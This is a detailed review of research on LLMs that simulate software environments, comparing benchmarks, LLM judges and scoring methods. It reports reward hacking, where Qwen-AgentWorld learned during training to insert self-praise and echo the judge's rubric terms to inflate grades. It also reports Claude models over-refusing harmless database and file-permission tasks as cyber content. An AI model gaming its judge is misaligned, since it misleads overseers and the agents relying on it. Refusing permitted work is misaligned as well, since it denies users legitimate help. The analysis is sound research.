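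Qwen-AgentWorld learned to simulate in three stages. In the first, it learned to predict the next token in recorded sessions and in texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The team collected more than 10 million sessions in all. Many turns in these sessions teach very little because the tool just repeats its input, so the team ignored most of the errors the model made on those turns. In the second stage, the model trained on 7,094 examples that include written reasoning about what the environment would do next. The team produced these by having a general-purpose model answer each prompt three times and keeping the best answer if it was good enough. The third stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward weighted 90% on an LLM judge's grades and 10% on programs that check whether an answer is correct.

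Training raised the larger model's average score by 4 points and a smaller 35-billion-parameter model's by 8.7 points (from 47.73 to 56.39). It did not improve the larger model's score on tool calls.

These gains are hard to interpret because the judge in training used the same five dimensions as the judge in the benchmark, so a model could improve by simulating better or by learning what scores well on the rubric. In one experiment, the team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal sessions alone, starting from a model with no simulator training. The terminal score rose by 14.2 points and the search score from 20.2 to 32.0. The team thinks the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions. At least some of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in a way that scores well, since practice with a terminal can't have taught the model what is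 on the web, and the improvements appeared within the first ten training steps.

The team's second set of tests helps separate the two explanations by using programs to check whether a simulator follows special instructions, reproduces errors, and stays consistent over a long history. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored 67.12% on these tests, against 60.04% for Qwen3.5-397B, so the training improved more than the judge's scores. On search, though, the judge's score rose by 7 points while accuracy in the programmed checks fell from 63.50% to 58.95%. The programmed checks are only partly independent evidence, because the team kept only the test cases where the program and the rubric had agreed.

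The programmed checks also change the ranking. GPT-5.4 comes first with 72.93%, followed by two Claude models and then Qwen-AgentWorld, although the paper's text describes Qwen-AgentWorld as second. The change matters because the Qwen Team built the benchmark, wrote the rubric, chose the judge and trained the model that came first under that judge. That model's lead, 58.71 to 58.25, is best read as a tie. The team did keep the sources of its training data separate from those of the benchmark, and it published the scores that count against its model.

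### Where LLM judges go wrong

To see whether the choice of judge affects the results, the team had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 grade the same predictions. The grades differed in every domain, with Gemini the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest. The score of 58.71 can therefore be compared only with other scores from the same judge, and it isn't a percentage of correct answers. For this reason, Qwen's instructions for running the benchmark specify a dated version of GPT-5.2 as the judge.

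The rankings were much more stable. The team measured their agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. The team attributes this agreement to the real responses, which let the judges compare two texts instead of answering an open question about quality. That is plausible, though the team didn't repeat the comparison without the real responses.

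High correlations also don't show whether judges agree about closely matched models. If two judges rank 16 models identically except for swapping the first and second, ρ is still 0.997. Judges that agree may also share the same mistake. In the WebShop experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the higher grade to the page that lacked the one product the agent needed, and another judge that compares whole pages might easily do the same.

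LLM judges also make arithmetic mistakes. Saban and colleagues produced the reference answers for GlobeBench by running real software, then asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rate those answers. On nine of the 78 items that six people had also rated, every person gave full marks for consistency and the judge gave a low mark. In five of the nine, the judge had recalculated a sum, count or code from the history and got a different result from the software.

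GlobeBench therefore applies fixed rules first, using a program to settle every case where the prediction provably matches or contradicts the reference. An LLM judge scores only the remaining cases, such as a game outcome worded differently from the reference. One wrong value fails the whole answer. GlobeBench also objects to grading a response as a whole, as AgentWorldBench does, because a low grade doesn't show which ability was missing. Each GlobeBench item instead tests a single skill. The cases left for the judge are still difficult. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with a provisional human-style adjudication on 79% of 130 borderline examples.

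A simulator trained against a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. During reinforcement learning, Qwen-AgentWorld began to add self-praise to its output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its grades went up, but the simulation did not improve. This would be especially harmful in a simulated booking system, where an agent would take the praise as confirmation that the booking had gone through.

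The Qwen Team used three remedies for self-praise. The programmed checks supplied a part of the reward that flattery couldn't affect. The rules on exact matching meant praise earned no credit where the response had to contain specific content. A program passed only the predicted response to the judge, so the model's reasoning couldn't influence the grade. The team doesn't report how much self-praise remained.

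### Asking which response is real

A judge can also be tested with a version of the Turing test, in which it sees the real and simulated responses in random order and has to say which is real. The Qwen Team used this test to choose its judge, reasoning that a model that can pick out the real response must be noticing the small differences that careful grading depends on. GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy. The team also used accuracy on this test to improve the judges' instructions. But a judge might pass the test by recognising a habit of style in the simulated response, without ever noticing a wrong number.

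The team also tried the same idea as a training reward, rewarding the simulator when a judge took its output for real, but the model barely improved. This is because the judge can only guess when a prediction is identical to the real text, so even a perfect prediction gets no reward half the time.

An invented example shows how large this problem can be. Suppose a judge spots a faulty answer 80% of the time. A perfect answer then earns the reward with probability 0.5 and a faulty one with probability 0.2, so perfect answers do better on average. But reinforcement learning works from a small number of attempts. If it compares one perfect answer with one faulty one, the perfect answer gets the higher reward only 40% of the time. The faulty answer gets the higher reward 10% of the time, and the two tie the other 50%. By contrast, a rubric that includes a reference answer should give an exact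 copy of that answer full marks every time.

The guessing matters much less when the purpose is to choose a judge. All the candidates can judge the same pairs, the guesses average out over many pairs, and the choice depends only on which candidate is right most often.

The failure doesn't show that such rewards never work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used one successfully to train models that imitate particular people in conversation. Their judge compares the real person's message with the simulated one and answers on a scale from 1 (the real message is more likely to be human) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

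r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

where s is the judge's answer. A judge that can't tell the two apart can answer 4, which gives a steady 0.5 instead of a random 0 or 1. The cap at 5 is there because early versions of the model learned to write messages that the judge found *more* human than the real ones. When people took the test, they chose the simulated message over the real one 57% of the time for chat and 50% for Reddit comments.

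What is being simulated probably matters as well. Being hard to tell from the real thing is close to the goal when simulating a person, who could have said many different things, but a terminal displaying a known file has only one right output. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) applies the idea outside simulation. It rewards a weaker model for answers that a stronger model can't distinguish from its own, and reports gains of 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points on held-out tests in four domains.

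For environments, it is safer to use the test alongside other measurements. *WebWorld* (2026), which trains a simulator of websites, asks a judge which of two pages is more realistic, and separately has the judge grade whether the simulated page shows the correct effect of the agent's action. A page can look realistic but show the wrong effect, for example if the agent clicks "Delete" and the item is still on the page.

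### Results from outside the Qwen Team

In October 2026, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reported scores on four of the seven domains, using the official judge. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol both with the benchmark's standard prompt and with their own system, in which the model keeps a record of the session and can consult notes compiled from recordings of the environment.

| Domain | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol with record and notes |
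|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 57.73 | 55.76 | 65.42 |
| Software engineering | 68.49 | 65.87 | 70.59 |
| Android | 60.20 | 62.80 | 65.10 |
| Websites | 50.98 | 54.23 | 59.55 |

The full system scores higher than every model in the Qwen Team's results for these domains, without any training of the model. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the system has information that the other models lacked. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scores within 3 points of the older GPT-5.4 in all four domains. This suggests that the scores are limited partly by missing information about the particular environment, which a stronger general model doesn't supply.

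The notes help more when the recordings closely match the test. Together, the notes and the record of the session added about 18 points on the 42 terminal samples whose tasks also appeared in the recordings, but fewer than 4 points on the other 312. A company that wants to simulate its own booking system using months of logs is probably closer to the first case.

The same paper breaks the scores down by dimension, and here the averages turn out to hide a good deal. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol has nearly the same total for websites (54.23) as for terminals (55.76):

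| | Format | Factuality | Consistency | Realism | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 66.2 | 41.7 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Websites | 92.8 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 58.5 | 37.5 |

The simulated websites have almost perfect structure, but their content is mostly wrong or missing. The terminal output is mediocre in most respects. The websites might be good enough for an agent learning where to click, but not for one that has to report a price from the page. The notes and record raise Factuality for websites only to 43.6, well below the 93.8 for Format.

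## Can a model predict the next state when it is shown the current one?

When a simulator gives a wrong answer on AgentWorldBench, the score doesn't show whether the simulator lost track of the state or misjudged the action's effect. The difference matters for fixing the simulator, because keeping a written record of the state helps with the first problem but not the second. Benchmarks that supply the true current state separate the two, because the model has nothing to remember and its mistakes must come from predicting the transition or writing down the answer.

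### Text games

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a dataset of 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday tasks and simple science. Each state is a structured list of objects, about ten on average, with properties such as temperature and location. They gave GPT-4 the state, an action and usually the game's rules, and asked for the next state.

GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of action-driven changes, such as a sink turning on, but at most 49.7% of environment-driven ones, such as the cup in the sink filling with water. When something was supposed to change, it predicted the whole transition correctly at most 59.9% of the time. In predicting whole transitions, it often left out environment-driven changes, including some that it got right when it predicted only those changes. It made few errors on simple on/off properties. Most of its errors involved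 arithmetic, such as calculating a rising temperature, or everyday and scientific knowledge.

The rules made a large difference. Without them, GPT-4 got fewer than a quarter of the environment-driven changes right. Four of the researchers also took the test and averaged 80%, compared with GPT-4's 49%. This exaggerates the gap, because they used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a far smaller model has since come close to its overall score. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these games, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. It scored 63.2% overall, against 64.8% for GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 on transitions where nothing changes, but scored only 33.8% on transitions where something does, against GPT-4's 51.6%. Reinforcement learning had added about 45 points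 to its score on transitions without changes and about 10 to its score on those with changes. An overall average can therefore hide how well a simulator predicts changes, which is usually what people want to know.

### EnvSimBench and its two scores

EnvSimBench (Liu et al., May 2026) uses small software systems rather than games. One manages mutual funds, for example, and another verifies phone logins. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini used the systems' tools while a program recorded the stored data before and after each call. The benchmark contains 400 of these recorded calls, from 167 systems.

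The prompt includes the tool's source code, so the model doesn't have to guess any rules, only work out what the code would do with the given data. The task therefore isolates the ability to apply known rules unusually well, but it is a little artificial because anyone who has the code can normally run it. Liu and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to environments whose rules are implicit.

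They score the two parts of each answer separately:

FM = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

CM = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′, otherwise 0

*Feedback Match* (FM) requires the predicted reply, ô, to be exactly the same text as the real one, o. *Config Match* (CM) requires the model's list of changes, Δ̂, to turn the current state, s, into exactly the true next state, s′. The table applies both scores to the hotel booking, where the room's status, the free-room count and the log should all change.

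| Simulated reply | Simulated changes | Feedback Match | Config Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Booking confirmed" | All three correct | 1 | 1 |
| "Booking confirmed" | Count of free rooms left at 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Your room is booked" | All three correct | 0 | 1 |
| "No rooms available" | None | 0 | 0 |

Neither score gives partial credit, so getting two of the three changes right counts for no more than getting none.

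### What seven models scored

Liu and colleagues tested seven large models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched off. In 100 of the samples the state should stay the same, because the tool either rejects the request or only looks something up. The models' Config Match scores on each of these two types ranged from 97.5% to 100%. In the other 300 samples the state should change, and the scores ranged from 10.0% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23.0% (Qwen3.5-397B).

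The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always returned an empty list of changes would get 100% on the first 100 samples. That program would get 25% on the whole benchmark, which is the best baseline for the highest overall Config Match among the seven models, 42.3%. Many of the models did return an empty list for actions that should have changed five or more things.

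Accuracy falls steeply as the number of changes grows. The original set has only four to six samples each for 9, 11 and 12 changes, so one sample can move a score by as much as 25 points. Liu and colleagues later built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes. The table gives the range of Config Match scores across the seven models.

| Number of changes | Original benchmark | Larger set |
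|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |
| 8–12 | 0–25% | 0–10% |

The hotel booking needs three changes, so these models would probably have stored it correctly about a quarter to a third of the time. Saban and colleagues found a similar fall in accuracy in GlobeBench as an action's effects spread, although in GlobeBench the model also has to infer the state.

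Liu and colleagues call this drop the *state-change cliff*. Some of it comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, which requires every change in a step to be right, so the chances of getting each one right multiply. Gemini scored 81% on steps with one change in the larger set, so if its errors were independent, it would score 66% on steps with two changes and 35% on steps with five. It actually scored 39% and 5%, so the scoring can't explain the whole drop. Steps with many changes also seem to contain changes that are harder to predict.

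The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. Scores partly recover at seven changes, so the drop is not quite a cliff. Liu and colleagues looked at the steps with seven or more changes that models got right and found that nearly all were repetitive. For example, one call blocks a property's calendar from 1 to 10 May, which makes ten changes that are identical apart from the date. Another type overwrites every field of one record with values copied from the request. By contrast, verifying a one-time password requires five unrelated changes in three different places, and none of the seven models got all five.

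### When the reply is right and the state is wrong

The second row of the hotel table shows the most serious failure, because the agent cannot tell from the reply that the record is wrong.

The models often gave exactly the right reply while getting the state wrong. Liu and colleagues report in their main text that, on steps with at least three changes, the replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were exactly right in 50–64% of the cases where the state was wrong. Their breakdown by number of changes, which goes up to six, gives higher shares for the same four models, from 58% to 100% apart from one figure of 23%. The two sets of figures are inconsistent. The breakdown implies that GLM-5's share for steps with three or more changes is at least 75%, so the main text probably understates the problem.

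One likely reason is that the model can often copy a reply, such as a success message, from the tool's source code, but to get the state right it has to follow what every line of that code does to the data.

The models were particularly weak at adding new entries to the record, such as a line in a log. When the correct answer included a new entry, they left out new entries in 68–79% of the failures with three or more changes. In one sample, an agent returns a piece of equipment, and the real tool updates four fields and adds a log record. None of the models got this right. In the hotel, the booking log would be the part most likely to be wrong.

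Other failures are visible in the reply. The real tool accepts a call that adds three wildlife sightings, but four models rejected it for reasons that appear nowhere in the code they were given. DeepSeek-V3.2 said the sightings were duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The other three said ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. In another sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state in the prompt listed it as "in progress".

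Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 rarely gave an exact reply with a wrong state. This doesn't seem to make them safer simulators, though Liu and colleagues suggest it might, since the two models' errors are more likely to show. Their replies often failed only because they left off the structure around the message, returning "Security not found" without the field that marks the call as unsuccessful. Claude did this even when its state was perfect. On the 20 refused requests, it scored 100% on Config Match but 15% on Feedback Match. A mismatched reply is therefore not much use as a sign that the state is wrong, and someone would need the real reply to notice the mismatch.

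### Reasoning and unpredictable values

Switching reasoning off could have understated the models' ability, since reasoning should help them follow code step by step. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning on, and Config Match on steps that change the state rose to between 19.0% and 24.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 10% to 19%, but the other six models' scores changed by less than 3 points.

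With reasoning, Claude's Feedback Match on the same steps rose from 12% to 61%, but its Config Match rose only from 17% to 20%. Reasoning seems to have mostly helped it write replies in the right format.

This is surprising, because reasoning helps a lot on a closely related task. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) gave models a program and its input and asked them to predict, without running it, what it would print or what values some of its variables would have partway through. Reasoning raised accuracy by 33 to 55 points. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 25.2% to 74.8%. With reasoning, it correctly predicted 93.0% of the printed outputs on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones, but only about 65% of the variable values. Predicting the state was again harder than predicting the output, but the scores were far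 higher than in EnvSimBench.

The two studies tested different models, which may account for some of this. Chen and colleagues also used only programs that give the same result every time they run. Every answer in their test can be worked out from the prompt, which isn't true of EnvSimBench.

Many of EnvSimBench's tools store the time they run or create an ID from it. The prompt doesn't include the current time, so the model can't know these values. In the password example, Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields that change, but its value for the stored time was off by 34 seconds. It scored zero on Config Match, the same as GPT-5.4, which predicted no changes.

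Liu and colleagues found unpredictable values of this kind in 23–28% of the failures on steps with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 steps of that size, and 28% of those failures involved such a value. Even if it had got everything else right in those cases, ignoring the unpredictable values would have raised its score on these steps only from 19% to about 42%.

The 23–28% figure leaves out steps with one or two changes, and at least one of those is also impossible to predict. Completing the task described above changes two fields, its status and its completion time. If such pairs of changes are common, they would help explain why scores fall so far between one change and two, but Liu and colleagues don't report how common they are.

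### The limits of exact matching

Real software can fail to exactly match a recording of its own earlier run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the code from 71 recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of working apps for testing agents. The agent had failed its task in every recording, and each rerun used fresh copies of the apps. Only 42 reruns matched their recordings in printed text, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

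Most of the mismatches were trivial. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match, the text first differed in the expiry details of a login token. Liu and Lu let those 25 runs finish and found that 24 ended with the right database changes and test results. They couldn't determine the outcome of the other one. In another experiment, two copies of the apps received the same password reset request. They gave the same reply but stored different data because the reset code is random, so Config Match would have counted one copy of the real system as a failed simulation of the other.

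A test can ignore the exact values of fields that vary at random, but it should still check which of them are equal. Running the real tool twice, at different times and with different random numbers, would reveal most of these fields. Liu and Lu describe a run that logs in repeatedly, where logging out cancels the current login token. In one reconstruction, the current token was the same as an earlier one, so the earlier one stopped working too and a later request to create a playlist failed. In the other, the two tokens were different and the request succeeded. Likewise, a simulated hotel can make up any booking reference, provided that the confirmation and the log show the same one.

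*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) uses a looser standard. A language model stands in for software that another program depends on, so that developers can test that program without the real software. A simulated response passes if it has the right structure and the values that the calling program reads match the real ones, allowing for differences such as rounding. The simulation passed in 93% of 110 test scenarios when the prompt included the software's source code, and in 18% when it did not.

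The 93% is compatible with the much lower 10–23% in EnvSimBench because MIRAGE checks only what the calling program can see. That makes it closer to Feedback Match, on which GLM-5 scored 82% even when the state had to change. Zhang's scenarios run over several requests, so a wrong state can be detected if a later reply depends on it. A wrong value that no later request uses would go unnoticed, which is harmless in that test but might not be in another.

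LLM judges can also ignore irrelevant differences, but they make errors of their own, as they did in AgentWorldBench and GlobeBench. For stored data, it would probably be more reliable to use a program that compares every predictable field exactly and checks that random values have the right format and agree with each other.

### A small model trained for the job

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base as a simulator, using 6,230 recorded steps from outside the benchmark's 167 environments. The model has about a hundredth as many parameters as Qwen3.5-397B but scored higher on Config Match, with 45.3% against 42.3%, the best score among the large models. Its Feedback Match was 79.5%, and the best was 80.5%.

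The small model's 3-point lead is only 12 samples out of 400, and it shrinks to seven samples against Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on, which reached 43.5%. The small model's advantage came from steps with one to four changes. It scored 2% on steps with five changes, and 12% on steps with seven to twelve, compared with 28% for GLM-5. Still, it can compete with much larger models, and it costs far less to run.

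The results depended heavily on the choice of training data. A version trained only on steps that change the state had an even higher Config Match, 47.5%. But it gave no correct replies on the 100 samples where nothing should change, because it tended to report a successful update whatever had happened. An agent using this simulator would receive success messages for failed actions. In an earlier experiment with about 5,000 training steps, adding written reasoning to the examples lowered Config Match from 35.0% to 30.3%.

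Liu and colleagues tested whether the small model was useful in practice by putting it into EnvScaler, a system that generates new environments for training agents and keeps those that pass a quality check. EnvScaler kept 191 environments when it used several large models and 204, or 6.8% more, when it used the small model instead, at less than a tenth of the cost. The researchers admit that this test is circular, because the quality check overlaps with the small model's training data. The 13 extra environments could mean that the small model simulates better, or only that it was trained on the kind of data that passes the check. Liu and colleagues did not train agents in the two sets of environments and compare them on a real task, which would have helped to show which explanation is right.

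## Can a model track a state it has to infer from the history?

EnvSimBench gives the model the full state before every prediction. In practice, a simulator often has only the transcript and has to infer the state from it. For example, it must work out how many hotel rooms are free before it can predict what a booking will do. GlobeBench (Saban et al., October 2026) tests inferring the state and predicting the response together. Each of its 1,632 items gives the model a history and a final action, and the correct answer is the response the researchers got by running that action in software.

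In one item, a player who has already reached a game's crafting limit tries to craft again. The game refuses, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted "Crafted one charge for banana (2/2)". That is a reasonable guess from the last action alone, but an event eleven turns earlier rules it out. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 got this item right.

### Building and grading an item

The researchers generate items from templates. A template fixes the order of the actions, such as writing a file, changing a permission and reading the file back, while the names and numbers vary at random. The researchers add filler, such as reading an unrelated file, to put more distance between the deciding event and the final action. Some items run on existing software, including databases, a business system called Odoo, text adventures and chess programs. But 955 items run on small programs that the researchers wrote for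 the benchmark, with rules they invented.

The 19 skills fall under four capabilities, and many fall under more than one. The examples here apply four of the skills to the hotel.

| Capability | What it requires | Example of a skill |
|---|---|---|
| State coherence | Agreement with everything earlier in the history | *Contradiction detection*: a room that is booked in the calendar is also booked in the room list |
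| Causal correctness | The right effects from each action | *Partial failure*: if a group booking must succeed as a whole and one room is taken, no room gets booked |
| Interface fidelity | The real system's fields, level of detail and errors | *Error fidelity*: a request for room 999 returns "no such room", not "room occupied" |
| Constraint enforcement | Valid actions succeed and forbidden ones fail | *Quota enforcement*: a guest with a limit of three bookings can't make a fourth |

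Each item must pass twelve quality checks. Running the action again must give the same answer, simple shortcuts must fail, and no other answer may be equally defensible. Another check removes or shuffles the relevant history to confirm that the item can't be solved as intended without it. An LLM judge carries out some of these checks.

The grader's fixed rules pass an answer if it matches the real response in text, in structure, in numbers within a set tolerance, or in the type of error and the object it concerns. GPT-5.6 Terra judges the cases the rules can't settle, without being told which model wrote the answer. The grader records formatting separately, so correct data wrapped in extra markup still passes. A program that normally reads the real system's output might therefore be unable to read a simulated answer that passed.

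### Reach-back and impact radius

Saban and colleagues define *reach-back* as the number of turns since the deciding event. In the hotel example, the agent checks availability three turns after the booking, so the reach-back is 3.

The researchers count reach-back differently for what they call audits, in which the final action requests a long report that depends on events throughout the history. They count from the earliest of those events, which is often the first action, so an audit's reach-back is close to its total length. The longest is 1,680 turns.

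*Impact radius* describes how far the final action's effects spread.

| Level | What the action changes | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Looking up free rooms, or trying to book an occupied one |
| L1 | One thing that it names | Changing the price of room 101 |
| L2 | Two or more things that it names | Changing the prices of rooms 101 and 102 |
| L3 | At least one thing that it doesn't name | Booking room 101, which also lowers the free-room count |

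### What the models scored

GPT-6 Astra solved 49.57% of the items, and the next best model, Grok 4.6, solved 28.13%. Only four items were solved by all 20 models, and 631 were solved by none. Another 199 were solved only by Astra. The newest models in the study date from September 2026.

Mean success was 43.5% when nothing should change and 5.1% at L3, where things that were not named should change too. It was 42.3% when the task required reaching back at most 40 turns and 11.4% when it required reaching back further.

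Most wrong answers would be hard for an agent to notice. When the real action succeeded, 68% of wrong answers also reported success but gave a wrong state.

The models solved 53% of the 155 items where the action should fail, and 16% of the rest. They wrongly predicted success on only 7% of these 155 items. This is limited evidence that a simulator would refuse forbidden actions, because 89 of the 155 items come from one template, in which the action names something that doesn't exist. Noticing a made-up file name is easier than noticing that a guest has reached a booking limit. Among templates that produce both successes and failures, the solve rates for the two differed by less than 5 points.

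### An audit of weighted votes

Many of the items that only Astra solved are long audits that depend on a value the history never shows. Saban and colleagues analyze one of them, in which a system manages a set of resources, each with a number called its capability. Sponsors vote on requests to change a resource's status. The system allows a request if the weighted votes reach a threshold and the resource's current status matches the one specified in the request.

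The first action in the history states the formulas:

weight of sponsor p = 1 + ((capability + 17p + 13r) mod 5)

status = (capability + version) mod 4

Here "mod" means the remainder after division, and r is the resource's number. In this case, r is 33 and the version is 60. A status of 0 means provisioned, 1 active, 2 suspended and 3 retired.

The resource starts with a capability of 819, which then changes 48 times. The system reports only whether it applied each change, so the model has to track the value itself. The final action comes 720 turns after the formulas and includes a request to move the resource from active to suspended, with votes from sponsors 11, 2 and 16.

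| | Real system and GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 89 | 262 |
| Weights of the three sponsors | 1, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 4 |
| Total vote (5 needed) | 5 | 9 |
| Current status | active | suspended |
| Decision | allowed | refused, because the status is not active |

Grok's arithmetic is right at every step. A capability of 262 would give weights of 4, 1 and 4 and a status of suspended. Its only mistake on this request was starting from the wrong capability, which reversed the decision. The refusal also cancelled the rest of the batch. Over the whole audit, Grok had the wrong capability for all 12 resources and approved none of the 12 requests that the real system carried out.

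The benchmark has 76 audits of this kind. Astra passed 56, GPT-5.5 passed three, Grok passed one and the other 17 models passed none. Astra gave the exact capability for 84% of the requests and Grok for 4%. When Grok was wrong, it gave an earlier true value of the same resource 31% of the time, compared with about 7% expected from picking possible values at random. This suggests that Grok often missed an update, although 262 was never the true value in this example.

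The models also differ in how often they make the right decision when they have the state right. In these audits and a closely related kind, Grok and three other strong models did so in 61–91% of such requests, while Astra did so in over 99%. The gap in tracking is still far larger. An ordinary program would store the capability in a variable, which is a strong argument for keeping the state outside the model.

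Some models barely attempted the calculations. On 357 audits from seven templates, including this one, GPT-6 Sol declined to answer 285, typically after about 1,300 tokens of reasoning. Astra typically wrote about 28,700 tokens on the same audits. Astra's score therefore partly reflects its tendency to carry out long calculations, but length alone can't explain its lead over Grok, which wrote several times as much as Astra on the long L3 items.

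GlobeBench fails a whole answer if one value is wrong, which can be harsh. In another audit, GPT-5.5 gave a balance of −95 instead of −94, which also put a total off by one, but the other 88 fields were correct. Across the 51 audits of that kind, Grok, GPT-5.5 and two other models got 74–93% of the balances right. Grok passed 29 of the audits and Astra passed all 51. Failing the answer is probably right for a bank, but an agent that needs only one balance would usually get the right number.

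Each GlobeBench item also covers only one step from a true history, so Grok's wrong capability never enters the history of a later item, as it would if the simulator kept running.

### Distance, breadth or the type of item?

The GlobeBench paper says in its abstract that accuracy falls as actions affect more of the environment, but its appendices give good reasons to doubt that the benchmark shows this.

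Of the 977 items at L3, 945 are audits. The researchers assigned the audits to L3 because their answers depend on many parts of the environment, without measuring what the final action changed. For other items, they compared the state before and after the action. The fall in accuracy disappears when only the measured items count:

| Level | Mean success, all items | Mean success, measured items | Number of measured items |
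|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 43.5% | 43.5% | 552 |
| L1 | 27.1% | 49.2% | 18 |
| L2 | 27.5% | 36.9% | 44 |
| L3 | 5.1% | 51.9% | 24 |

The measured groups above L0 are too small to show that breadth doesn't lower accuracy, but they do show that the 5.1% score applies to long audits rather than to unnamed changes in general. The models solved 38% of another 32 items that directly test whether a change reaches everything it should. GlobeBench therefore gives little independent support to EnvSimBench's finding that accuracy falls as the number of changes grows.

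The effect of distance has the same problem. Nearly all the L3 items have a reach-back of more than 40 turns, and they make up most of the items at that distance. Among items from the same template, those beyond 40 turns scored 1.8 points *higher* than the shorter ones, a difference small enough to be chance. But only 21 templates produce both short and long items, and nearly all of their long items reach back about 300 turns or less. The audits of 720 turns or more have no short versions, so the data can't show whether their length makes them hard.

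Astra's scores suggest that distance is not the main cause. It solved 11% of the items with a reach-back between 400 and 600 turns, but 47% of those between 600 and 800 and 57% of those between 1,000 and 1,200. The 400 to 600 range contains many items from four templates that Astra failed at every distance. Separating the possible causes would require running the same audit at several lengths while keeping the number of hidden updates fixed.

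The names of the skills can mislead for the same reason. Most of the access control category consists of long audits like the weighted vote, so the models' average score of under 7% doesn't necessarily mean that simulators let agents do things they have no permission to do. Astra solved 148 of the category's 224 items, and the next best model solved only 20.

The 631 unsolved items may also not all be fair. The answers come from running software, and the researchers wrote a second version of the voting system that reproduced all 76 of the original's answers. But the six people who checked the benchmark saw few of the hard items. Of the 78 released items that all six scored, only six were at L3. GPT-5.6 Terra gave low marks to the correct answers for 392 items, and the researchers set those items aside for manual review. GPT-5.6 Terra made arithmetic mistakes as a judge, so a low mark alone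 doesn't show that an item is faulty.

### When the simulator refuses to answer

Four Claude models refused a large share of the items, and GlobeBench counts every refusal as a failure. Anthropic's stated reason was nearly always "violative cyber content". Safety filters that look for hacking can also block harmless work on databases and file permissions, and GlobeBench has a lot of both. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 coding items but only 11 of the 334 games.

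| Model | Refused | Success, all items | Success, games only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 49.6% | 53.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 28.1% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 26.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 21.6% | 50.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 7.3% | 19.8% |

On games, Claude Fable 5.1 nearly matches Astra and is far ahead of Grok, although it ranks tenth overall. Its overall score reflects Anthropic's filters more than its ability to track a state.

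Counting refusals as failures makes sense when choosing a simulator, because one that won't respond is useless, but it makes less sense when measuring what language models can do. Excluding refusals would give Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 44.9%, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the score would cover a different and possibly easier set of items than the other models faced.

Other benchmarks have had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and handed them to an older Claude model. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models on the tasks it completed alone, and on tasks where the older model wrote part or all of the answer. GlobeBench could similarly compare all 20 models on the items that no model refused.

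### Models built to be simulators

Two of the 20 models were trained specifically to simulate environments, and neither did well. Qwen-AgentWorld came 15th with 14.5%. On the items that test whether an environment fails exactly when it should, it solved 11 of 112, while the typical general-purpose model solved about 61. The comparison didn't include the model Qwen-AgentWorld was trained from, so the results don't show whether the simulation training helped or hurt.

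The other was the Digital World Model from Patronus AI, the company behind GlobeBench. Patronus AI (2026) announced its Digital World Models in June, along with $50 million in new funding. Four months later, its simulator ranked 19th on the company's own benchmark, with a score of 5.2%. The company clearly didn't design the test to flatter its product, though it has an interest in showing that general-purpose models make poor simulators.

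GlobeBench also doesn't test that product the way customers are meant to use it. Patronus AI's *AI World Models* explains that the user supplies the environment's state, tools and rules in separate fields. In its example, an airline's booking system must offer a passenger a new flight, and the input lists the available seats, fares and change fee. GlobeBench sends a single conversation, from which the model must find or infer all of this. Even with the state supplied, the simulator needs to reason. With reasoning switched off, it returned an amount due of £181 next to a cost breakdown totalling £145.

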